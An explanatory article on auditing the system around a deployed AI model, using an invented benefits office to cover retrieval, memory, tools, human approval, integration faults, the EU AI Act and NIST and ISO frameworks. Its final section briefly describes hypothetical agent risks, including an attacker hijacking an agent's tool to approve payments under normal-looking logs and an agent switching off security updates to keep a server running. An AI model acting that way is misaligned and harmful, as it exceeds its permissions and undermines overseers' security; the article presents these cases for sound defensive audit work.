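# Auditing the system around a deployed AI model: data, retrieval, access and human review

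## What surrounds a deployed AI model, and what does auditing it involve?

An AI model is a trained component that turns an input into an output. The language models behind most current assistants take in text and produce text. Such a model cannot open a file, look up a claimant or send a letter on its own. An organisation that wants it to do these things must add software that collects the user's question, fetches documents, passes them to the model and carries out whatever the output calls for. The organisation also has to decide who checks the results. The *deployed system* is the model together with everything that feeds it, carries out its outputs or checks them in real use. The *surrounding system* is everything in the deployed system except the model: data, retrieval, memory, tools, permissions, network connections, human review and the organisation's own rules.

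Auditing a deployed system means using evidence to check whether those parts meet stated requirements. Accountants and government auditors developed most of the method for ledgers, payrolls and ordinary computer systems. Much of it carries over, but they did not have to deal with a central component that can give different outputs for the same input.

### Where the model stops

The distinction between model and system can affect who is held responsible for a failure. In September 2025, a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that the court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model, because system-level components had led the model to produce the obscene output.

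The same researchers screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents looking for definitions. They found 83 for "AI system" and related terms and 43 for "AI model", with considerable inconsistency about the boundary between the two. For today's neural networks, they define the model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. This includes any small trained add-on that modifies those parameters. A system prompt (the standing instructions that the system supplies to the model with each request) is not part of the model, because nobody trained it. The temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and any collection of documents that the system searches while it runs are also outside the model. Filters that screen inputs or outputs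 are harder to classify, since some follow fixed rules and others contain trained parameters of their own. An auditor can reasonably treat a trained filter as a second, smaller model within the system.

Product labels are a poor guide to whether something is a model or a larger system. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. A buyer who thinks they have bought only a model may well have bought other components with it, such as safety filters.

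Some deployed systems are *agents*, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools, often over many steps. Sun and colleagues class agents as systems because an agent combines one or more models with parts such as memory stores and tools. People often say "the agent" when they mean the model, which causes problems in an audit because adding a tool changes the agent without changing the model.

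Whether the people belong in the system is less settled. An early framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many regulators have borrowed, allowed the part of an AI system that acts to be a human. Under that framework, a program that scores loan applicants forms an AI system only together with the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan. Sun and colleagues reasonably find this confusing as a definition, but it is still the right boundary for an audit, because the score affects nobody until the employee acts on it.

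### One request through a benefits office

In an invented example, a city benefits office uses an AI assistant to draft 1,000 decisions a week for 40 caseworkers, or five per caseworker each working day. The assistant makes 20,000 document retrievals a week from an index of 50,000 documents, about 20 for each draft. It keeps notes for each caseworker and can reach a list of approved internet addresses. Five of its 12 tools change records or send messages. A caseworker must approve every draft.

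Now suppose a caseworker asks it to draft a decision on a housing claim from a man who has just changed jobs.

A request starts with the user, and the rules on who may ask, and about whose file, limit every later step. If the system uses the caseworker's own access rights, her request can reach only the files she could open herself, but if it uses one shared account, her request can reach everyone's files.

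The software then adds the system prompt, which contains instructions to draft in plain language, apply the current rules, and stop and ask if a payslip is missing. These instructions influence what the model attempts, but they do not make any action impossible. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends enforcing human approval in the system itself where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a guardrail that exists only in the prompt.

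The next part is *retrieval*, which finds documents and places them in the model's input so that it can answer from them. Engineers often call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Here the search returns the earnings rules and the man's last two letters. Retrieval determines which facts the draft is based on, so if the index still holds last year's earnings limit, even an excellent model may apply that limit.

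*Memory* is information the system stores from one session and uses in later ones. The assistant's notes might record that this caseworker likes short letters. They might also record that she accepts a certain employer's payslips without a second document, which could change who gets money. IMDA also counts outside knowledge sources as memory, but an auditor has reason to keep them separate because, in the benefits office, staff maintain the document index while the assistant writes its own notes.

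The model receives all of this as one long input and produces text, which may be a draft or a request to use a *tool*, a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a database or an email account. The model supplies the tool's name and the values to put in, such as a claim number. Ordinary software then runs the tool, using a credential (a key, token or account that lets software act with certain permissions). The system can therefore carry out what the model proposes only if its tools and their permissions allow it. In the benefits office, seven tools can only read. The other five can change a claimant's record or deliver a message to someone, and the list of approved addresses limits where on the internet they can send data.

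IMDA distinguishes between an AI agent's *action-space* and its *autonomy*. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent can have a lot of autonomy and a small action-space, for example if it can only read files but freely chooses which ones to open.

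The draft then waits for human approval. The caseworker accepts, edits or rejects it, so this step determines which of the system's proposals become decisions. IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement, in which a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or only observes. One organisation can use several levels at once. Dayos, a software company used as a case study in the framework, lets its agent resolve about 60% of internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

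The benefits office's rule covers drafts. That looks cautious by comparison, but it leaves open whether the assistant may use one of those five tools to correct an address or write to the claimant for a missing payslip while preparing a draft. An auditor would want to know that early on.

Then a letter goes out, and a payment stops or continues. How bad a mistake is depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it. The office can correct a wrong database entry in a minute, but a man who has read that his housing support is ending may already have acted on it.

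Last, the system writes a *trace*, the ordered record of what it read, decided and did during a task. The trace doesn't affect this claim at the time, but it largely determines whether anyone can later work out what went wrong and which other claimants were affected.

### What makes a check an audit

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far an organisation meets the audit criteria.

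An *audit criterion* is the stated requirement against which the auditor judges the evidence. It can come from a law, a contract, a technical standard or the organisation's own policy. One example is "A caseworker approves every draft before the letter goes out." Evidence is information that bears on the criterion and that somebody else could verify, such as a log of approval times. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criterion, and in ISO's vocabulary it indicates conformity or nonconformity. The US Government Accountability Office expects more detail, and in its *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* a finding has a criterion, a condition, a cause and an effect. Suppose 12 letters left the benefits office before anyone approved them. The approval rule is the criterion and the 12 unapproved letters are the condition. The cause might be a tool that sends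 letters without waiting for approval, and the effect is that 12 people received a decision that no person had checked.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in US criminal justice, to show that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if they hold different ideas of fairness. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS and argued that it was biased because its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated across groups, meaning roughly that a given score implied the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Writing down the fairness criterion beforehand would have settled what the audit tested, but not whether that was the right thing to test.

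Independence means, at a minimum, that auditors do not judge their own work. ISO distinguishes internal audits, a customer's audits of an outside supplier, and audits by a third party such as a certifier or a regulator. For the benefits office, the city's audit team could do the internal audit, the city could audit its software vendor, and a government inspector could do the third-party audit. The type of audit does not determine how independent the auditor is in practice.

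None of this requires the auditor to explain why the model chose a particular sentence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) separates auditability from explainability for this reason. Explanations help, but an outsider can assess a system whose inner workings are opaque if the documentation, data trail and logs are good enough.

An *evaluation* is narrower than an audit and measures how a model or system performs on a set of tasks. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes evaluations as combining realistic test data, metrics that fit the purpose, and thresholds for an acceptable result. The benefits office might run 300 old claims through the assistant and count how many drafts reach the correct decision. An auditor can use that score as evidence, but would also ask whether the office tested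 the version it now runs and whether anyone acted on the errors.

*Continuous monitoring* watches the live system and raises an alarm when something drifts, for instance when caseworkers suddenly start rejecting twice as many drafts. An audit normally covers a set period and ends in a conclusion. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing to become a form of statistical monitoring that continuously estimates the risk that a deployed system is violating a constraint such as fairness or safety. Their reason is that data and users change after launch, and the correct answers often arrive late or never. This concern is sound, since an audit finished in March is weak evidence about a system whose document index changed in April. But people choose the monitor's thresholds and decide how to respond to its alarms. Those choices need an outside check as well, which is a reason to audit the monitoring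 too.

### Design tests and operating tests

Auditors spend much of their time on *controls*, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or correct failures. GAO sorts controls that depend on computer systems into user controls, which people carry out, application controls, which operate inside a particular program, and general controls, which apply across many systems. In the benefits office, the caseworker's approval is a user control. A check that rejects a payment above the legal maximum would be an application control, and a policy on who gets an account would be a general control.

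For every control, auditors use a *design test* to check whether it would work if people followed it, and an *operating test* to check whether it did work over a period.

A café's food safety rule shows the difference between testing a control's design and testing its operation. Staff must read the fridge thermometer at opening and closing, write down the temperature, and throw the food away if the reading is above 5 degrees. To test the design, an auditor assumes that everybody follows the rule perfectly and looks for what it would still miss. If the fridge cuts out at midnight and recovers by six, both readings will be good even though the food has spoiled. A thermometer that records its highest reading would close that gap. To test the operation, the auditor checks the past three months of the log. It may have no entries on Sundays, or a month of identical readings in the same ink, which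 would suggest that staff skipped checks or made up readings. Between these two tests, GAO also has auditors confirm that the control exists and is in use, which in the café means making sure that there is a thermometer in the fridge.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, also requires the person performing a control to have the competence and authority to do it. If a weekend worker correctly reads a temperature of 9 degrees but dares not throw out £200 of food without ringing the owner, the café is no safer, even though the worker wasn't careless.

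The same standard ranks four ways an auditor can test a control, from weakest evidence to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again themselves. In the café, the auditor would question the manager, watch a check, read the log, and measure the fridge's temperature with their own thermometer. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Testing over a longer period gives more evidence. A single missed reading doesn't necessarily mean the control is ineffective, since the PCAOB accepts that an effective control can have some deviations. An auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working.

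Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, which follows one transaction, such as the housing claim above, from its origin to the final record, using the same documents and software as the staff. A walkthrough is usually enough to judge design. At the claim's approval step, the auditor would check whether the software holds the letter back or the system prompt only contains an instruction to wait. The auditor would also check whether the caseworker can see the documents behind the draft and has the authority to reject it.

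Checking that the approval step works in practice takes more evidence. The assistant produces 13,000 drafts in a 13-week quarter, and the auditor can take a sample and compare the time of each approval with the time its letter went out. This shows whether somebody clicked "approve" first, but not whether they read the draft. A log that contains only approvals deserves the same suspicion as the month of identical fours.

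## Why is testing the model not enough?

A model can pass every test its provider runs and still produce wrong decisions once an organisation connects it to documents, tools and staff. Suppose the model in the invented benefits office reaches the right decision on 98% of claims when it has the right documents, but the search supplies those documents for only 90% of claims. For the other 10%, the search supplies last year's earnings limit, which makes the draft wrong. Out of 1,000 drafts a week, 100 are wrong because of the old limit and another 18 because the model misapplied the current one. Suppose also that, in a separate exercise, caseworkers with a correct rulebook beside them spotted 80% of wrong drafts. Anyone who combined the three results would expect about 24 wrong letters a week.

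In their daily work, though, the caseworkers check each draft against the documents that the assistant retrieved. A draft that applies the old limit matches the old document, so they approve all 100. They catch 80% of the other 18 wrong drafts, and about 104 wrong letters go out. All three test results were accurate. The mistake was assuming that caseworkers would catch retrieval errors as often as other errors, and nobody could have discovered this without testing the parts together.

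### Faults between the parts

*System integration* is the joining of parts into a working whole, and older industries audit it separately. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 jets crashed soon after takeoff, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) attributes the crashes largely to two integration failures. Boeing had changed how the software worked with the rest of the aircraft without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter the software's errors. Testing the software alone would not have shown how an unprepared crew would react to it.

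The comparison with AI is limited because aerospace has had integration audits since the 1960s and requires them for all aircraft, yet these faults still got through. The crashes are good evidence that harm can come from the way parts combine, but they don't support the claim that requiring an audit is enough to prevent it.

Davis and colleagues take four common integration faults from Winter's 2020 case study of aerospace systems. These invented examples show how all four can occur in an office.

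| Fault | What goes wrong | Invented example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sequencing | Parts act in the wrong order or hand over at the wrong moment | The assistant drafts a decision an hour before the month's payroll data arrives |
| Inadequate fail-safe margins | Adding or removing a part leaves less room for error | A new tool sends letters at once, ending the overnight delay in which staff used to catch mistakes |
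| Improper signalling | The people who need to know about a fault get no warning | Half the document index goes offline, and the search returns fewer documents without an error message |
| Unanticipated outputs | An unforeseen input produces behaviour that nobody planned for | A claimant sends one photograph of two people's payslips, and the assistant adds the incomes together |

A thorough model test might include the double payslip if somebody thought of it. The other three faults can appear even while the model works exactly as it did when the office bought it.

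Relying on an outside supplier creates another risk that accuracy scores don't measure. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. Davis and colleagues report that this disrupted more than 60 accounts and that Belo could appeal only through a Google Form.

### What the research on integration audits contains

Most measurement still focuses on the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues (2025) in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. Davis and colleagues then conducted a scoping review, a survey of what a body of literature covers, to find audits that examine how the parts of a system fit together. They searched six databases, added 77 documents from their own collection, and kept 58 of the 4,259 documents they screened.

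The searches ended in November 2024, before AI agents became common in office work. General-purpose, generative and multimodal systems (those that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images) make up only 29.3% of the 58 documents. Healthcare is the largest field of application, at 34.5%. The reviewers also left out standards from ISO and the engineering body IEEE, and they acknowledge that academic databases may under-represent work by industry and community groups. The figures describe published research, so companies may have been doing more in private.

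Davis and colleagues sort the audits by integration site, their term for where the joining happens, and give a medical example of each.

- *Inter-component integration* joins parts inside one AI system. An auditor might examine whether sending patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that change its output.
- *System-environment integration* joins one AI system to the place where people use it. Here the auditor might study how doctors work a hospital system's recommendations into their decisions about which patients to treat first.
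- *Multi-system integration* joins two or more AI systems. A commercial language model might summarise patient records and pass the summaries to a separate model that predicts clinical risk, and the auditor would follow an error from one into the other.

One deployment can contain all three. Coverage was weakest for faults that cross from one AI system to another. Auditors of general-purpose AI mostly assessed the supplier's model and the customer's application separately, and the two organisations rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. This gap matters to the benefits office because it buys its model and cannot inspect how the supplier built it.

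The literature is also young, and 65.5% of the 58 documents propose an audit method or describe one theoretically instead of applying an existing one. Together, the documents assess 33 different qualities, with an average of about seven per document, and one lists 18. Technical performance is the most common, assessed in 69.0% of documents, followed by transparency in 56.9%.

Only three of the qualities are specific to integration. Compatibility, which appears in six of the 58 documents (10.3%), concerns whether the connections between parts work, for example whether two programs run matching software versions. Completeness, which appears in five (8.6%), concerns whether a process has everything it needs. A heart-disease model that uses country of origin fails on completeness if the hospital's data can record only some countries. Oversight, which appears in four (6.9%), concerns who has the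 authority to decide and whether they use it. One study in this group examined whether social workers changed their own risk scores after seeing an algorithm's.

Davis and colleagues then compare the documents with three conditions that aerospace certification applies to an audit.

The first is an independent, external auditor, which most of the documents lack. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", nearly three-quarters describe an internal approach, and 46.6% involve the system's own developers. Developers often have the access and knowledge an auditor needs, but they may be judging their own work.

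Aerospace audits must also follow a systematic, traceable process set by a standard or certification scheme. Individual documents often set out a careful procedure, but together they use more than 28 approaches, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. An office that passed one of these audits might not pass another.

The remaining condition is that the evidence must come from the same level as the fault, so a claim about a whole system needs a test of the whole system. Davis and colleagues consider this condition met, but they included only audits that looked beyond the model, so the result follows from their selection. Their judgment still seems generous, because they note that one of the 58 documents claims to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measures only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of real cancers it detects).

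### How one layer overrides another

Several components can change the same text between a user's question and the final answer. Retrieval adds information, a system prompt changes how the model handles it, stored preferences adapt the answer to the user, and a filter removes things. Each component can strengthen, weaken or cancel another's effect. Neumann and Singh (2026) call the way these effects build up a *cascade* in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*.

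*Caught in the Cascade*, an earlier paper by Neumann and Singh, describes OpenAI's "chain of command" for ranking instructions, in which a developer's instructions can override a user's and OpenAI's platform rules can override both. Suppose a caseworker in the invented office has set a preference for one-page letters, while the office's system prompt requires a full explanation of appeal rights. If the explanation needs a second page, the model should follow the system prompt. But it has to apply that ranking while it writes, and it may not do so every time. An auditor therefore has to test the conflict repeatedly and count how often the model follows each instruction.

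A filter that runs after the model can delete text that the model was instructed to include. For example, the office might add a privacy filter to remove bank account numbers, which happen to have the same number of digits as claim references. The model would include the reference in a letter, as the system prompt requires, but the filter would remove it, and the claimant would receive a letter without the number needed for an appeal. The model would score full marks on this task, and the filter might score well too if its test set contained bank account numbers but no claim references.

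Retrieved documents have no fixed place in the ranking of instructions, but they can matter just as much. If the system prompt requires the assistant to stop when a payslip is missing, but an old guidance page allows staff to estimate the income, the model receives conflicting instructions. Testing the prompt without that page would miss the conflict.

Neumann and Singh describe a longer cascade in a hypothetical company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service then classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot's model receives a crisis plan along with the message and writes a reply to match, and the company ends up with a formal report on what may have been brief stress. Testing the model would show that it can recognise distress, while testing the finished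 application would reveal the escalation but might not show whether the database, the classifier or the plan caused it. The cause affects who has to fix the problem, since different organisations may run each part and see only their own.

Nobody has measured how common such cascades are. The chatbot is a thought experiment, and Neumann and Singh accept that escalation may sometimes be the right response. They cite research in which performance degraded along chains of small AI models, but their own papers present an argument and a research agenda, with no new measurements. The papers establish that component tests can miss these effects, which is reason enough to look for them in a system that decides people's housing support.

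### Which chatbot gave the wrong answer?

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions that voters commonly ask. The seven were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by the organisation's founder (Gardner, 2026), reports on 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

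In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or contained a factual error, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Each name in these figures covers a model plus a search tool, a system prompt and whatever safeguards the company has switched on, so the figures do not rank the models alone. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), part of the test used Claude's developer interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

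If the web results really are comparable, missing safeguards explain little of the error rate, and the finding applies to the product ordinary voters use. If they are not, "one in three" partly describes a configuration most voters would never use, though it would still be a useful warning to any company building a voting assistant on the developer interface. To find out, someone would have to put the same questions to both interfaces on the same days and publish the two error rates separately. If auditors write only "we tested Claude", readers can't tell which system the result describes.

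A model's answers also depend on the web pages it retrieves. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, point out that a model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to search the web for current facts about a race. On 20 October the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had already picked up its numbers. The firm's polls also appeared in AI answers about 15 races, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026). A model that accurately summarised a page reporting those polls would have passed a reading test but still misinformed the voter.

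Language also changed the results. For voting questions in Spanish, 32% of responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed that difference, so the description of what the auditor tested should include the language of the questions, the product, the interface and the date.

### Audits with a wider scope

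*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2025), by Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, divides the work between three audits, which Davis and colleagues match to their own integration sites. A *model audit* examines the model, including how the training data shaped it. An *application audit* assesses the effects of a particular product built on the model. A *governance audit* reviews the organisation behind the model, for example how it obtains and documents data and whom it allows to use the model.

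For the benefits office, the model's provider would have to give auditors access for the model and governance audits, because the city has no access to the training data. The city could commission the application audit itself, which would reveal the outdated earnings limit and the overly strict filter. Splitting the work this way makes each audit manageable, but it can reproduce the original problem on a larger scale. If the model auditor finds that accuracy drops on long inputs and the application auditor never hears about it, nobody will check whether 20 retrieved documents make the office's inputs too long. The auditors need to exchange findings while there is still time to act on them.

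Vadlamani and colleagues use a finer division, based on a report from the US standards agency NIST. They separate audits of an AI system's performance in use from *operational audits* of the infrastructure around it, such as data pipelines, logging and uptime. Four more categories cover human interaction with the system, safety and security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. The categories help auditors see what an audit has left out, but they aren't yet a set of ready methods. Vadlamani and colleagues say that human-AI interaction has no good benchmarks and no obvious starting point. Auditors also need a map of the system before they can apply any of the categories.

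### The case for testing the parts

Most testing still covers single components, for good reasons. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, lets different people repeat the same test and compare models on equal terms. The cost is also easier to share, because one laboratory can test a model once and thousands of organisations can use the result, whereas a test of the benefits office's combination of prompt, documents and tools helps mainly that office.

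Component tests are also better at finding causes. If an engineer changes only the filter and sees more errors, the filter is the likely cause. When a test of the whole system produces a bad letter, somebody still has to work out where the mistake began.

There are also too many possible systems for an auditor to test them all. The office's assistant has 12 tools. If staff can switch each one on or off, there are 4,096 possible sets of tools, before anyone changes the prompt or the model. Even a test of the one set in use goes out of date when somebody changes a part. In the voting study, social media supplied slightly more of the chatbots' citations overall than campaign websites did. But in October the products cited social media much less, and campaign websites overtook all social platforms combined, with about two and a half times as many citations. A study of the sources behind September's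 answers would have been partly out of date within weeks.

These arguments show that system tests are expensive and that their results soon go out of date, but not that a component score can replace them. The model's 98% score in the benefits office stays correct after the document index changes only because the test never measured what happens when the search returns the wrong document. Repeatability also has a drawback, since a supplier who knows the test can prepare for it. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted.

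Neumann and Singh want system-level audits to complement model evaluations, which is sensible. It is harder to decide how much system testing an organisation has time for. If the benefits office runs its test set of 300 old claims through the complete system, including the search and the filters, and each draft takes five minutes to check, a full run takes 25 hours of staff time. That is reasonable before the office switches to a new model or adds a tool that sends letters, but far too much for every small edit to the document index. After a small edit, the office could test just 20 claims that depend on the edited rule, which would take less than two hours.

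Old claims contain only situations that the office has already seen. The photograph of two payslips would not be among them until it had caused trouble once, so the office would also need some deliberately strange cases. The caseworkers should check the results on their normal screens, with the documents that the assistant retrieved. If they use a clean rulebook instead, they will repeat the mistake that let the old earnings limit through.

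## What can an auditor test the system against?

If the benefits office runs 300 old claims through its assistant and finds nine wrong drafts, the auditor needs a requirement to compare that result with. None of the main texts on AI governance sets an acceptable error rate for benefit decisions. The only law among them is the EU's AI Act, which is detailed, but its main duties for systems like this one do not apply yet. The others are several voluntary frameworks from standards bodies, cyber security agencies and governments.

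A law binds every organisation it covers, but a voluntary framework binds only an organisation that adopts it as policy or signs a contract requiring it. If an organisation ignores a framework that binds it, the auditor can report a nonconformity. Otherwise, the auditor can only recommend the framework.

Older laws also apply. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and up to date, and the benefit rules determine whether a letter is right, whatever software drafted it.

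### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and granting, reducing or withdrawing those benefits. The invented city's assistant drafts these kinds of decisions, so the list would be relevant if the city were in the EU.

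The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The vendor would have a weak case for calling its draft preparatory, because the draft proposes the decision itself. The exemption also never covers profiling, which includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch, so an auditor can ask to see that document.

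The Act divides duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The office would normally be a deployer. But if it buys a general-purpose assistant and uses it to decide benefits, a purpose the supplier never intended, the city legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties too. The original supplier must then share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give the city access for testing. The supplier has no such duty if its terms clearly ruled out turning the product into a high-risk system, so the auditor may get no documents. Davis and colleagues note that it remains unclear how much a customer can modify a system before new legal duties follow.

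**Data.** The Act's data governance article requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test a model to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article does not cover the office's 50,000 indexed documents, because the assistant reads them while it runs. They are input data, and the European Commission's *Article 26*, an online text of the deployer's duties, requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

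The article does not cover whether the data are current. An auditor could argue that last year's earnings limit is irrelevant to this year's claim, while the office could reply that a page about earnings limits is relevant to a claim about earnings. The office can avoid this dispute by writing its own requirement that the index contain only the rules now in force and clearly labelled older versions.

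A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for the benefits office, because if a claimant can appeal after eight months, it will need the log of what the assistant read when it drafted the decision.

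**Human oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively", with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. Awareness is a weak requirement, since a caseworker can know about automation bias and still approve 25 drafts a week without reading them. Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

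**Security and accuracy.** Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against people who try to alter how the system behaves. They must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, which gives the auditor a figure to test against. If the vendor declares 98% accuracy on housing claims, the auditor can repeat the test with the office's own documents and compare the results.

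Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it. The office would also have to tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

Public bodies must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. They may refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. An auditor should follow those references, because a privacy assessment may not cover the risk of a family losing its housing support by mistake.

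### When the duties start

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, which covers the benefits office. For AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers gave delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the main reasons.

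A system already in service on 2 December 2027 gets extra time to comply, as long as its design does not change significantly afterwards. For systems that public authorities use, the extra time ends on 2 August 2030. An assistant that the office launched in 2026 and did not significantly redesign would have until then, but one launched in January 2028 would have to comply from its first day.

Few AI products stay unchanged for that long. If the vendor replaces the model in 2028 and adds a tool that stops payments, the office may lose its extra time, depending on whether the change counts as significant. The auditor will need a dated record of every change to the system to work out which deadline applies.

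In December 2026, then, an auditor can report that the office is not ready for Article 26, but not that it has breached it. One general duty, since softened by the Omnibus, has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they need not guarantee a particular level. An auditor can check whether the office trained its caseworkers, but a caseworker's poor score in a quiz afterwards would not in itself be a breach.

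### Frameworks from NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework has four functions. An organisation writes down what the system is for and whom it could harm (*map*), tests for those harms (*measure*), decides what to do about the results, including when to switch the system off (*manage*), and assigns responsibility for all of this (*govern*).

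The framework divides these functions into 72 desired outcomes. One is that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight. The benefits office could achieve much of that with a well-written procedure, even if caseworkers ignored it. The framework is therefore more useful for finding subjects missing from an audit plan than for deciding whether a control works.

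NIST's 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI is even less like a set of requirements. It describes what makes monitoring difficult in each of the six categories that Vadlamani and colleagues took from it. An auditor can use it to question an organisation's monitoring plan, but not to find the organisation non-compliant.

NIST's planned security overlays should be closer to what an auditor needs. NIST has a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems, and an *overlay* selects controls from it and adapts them to a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST released a concept paper for public comment that proposed overlays for five cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Drafts were to follow. The benefits office could need the overlays for both assistants and single agents, because its assistant drafts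 text and uses tools that change records. Before using an overlay as a criterion, the auditor has to check whether NIST has finalised it and record the version, because controls in a draft may still change.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a *management-system standard*. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, but not for how accurate an AI system must be. The organisation must set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits, have its leaders review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An outside body can then certify the organisation.

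An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, the origin of data, event logs and suppliers. The organisation need not use them all, but it writes a *statement of applicability* that records which controls it chose and why it left out the others. An auditor who receives a certificate should first read this statement and the certificate's scope, because a vendor's valid certificate might cover its model development team but not the team that runs the city's document search.

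Even a certificate with the right scope would not show that the letters are correct. The office could produce 118 wrong drafts a week and still meet much of the standard if it measured the errors, recorded them and was following a plan to reduce them. Without such a system, though, these errors might go unnoticed.

### Guidance for AI agents

Six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have written more specific guidance for AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate them with hypothetical cases.

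- *Privilege risks* come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. A purchasing agent can reach the finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one of its minor tools, inherits all that access and approves payments, and the logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action.
- *Design and configuration risks* come from insecure set-up. A customer support system checks an agent's permissions only when it starts, so an attacker who takes over a component later can keep using the old approval.
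- *Behaviour risks* arise when an agent acts in ways that nobody intended. An agent with the goal of keeping a server running might switch off security updates because they require restarts.
- *Structural risks* come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent invents a fact, and the next agents in the chain accept it as true.
- *Accountability risks* make it hard to trace a result to its cause. Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and each keeps only a fragment of the record.

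The agencies give no figures for how often any of this happens. The categories also overlap, since the attack on the purchasing agent leaves a misleading record too. The categories are still a practical way to organise an audit because each requires different evidence, such as permission lists for privilege risks and linked logs for accountability risks.

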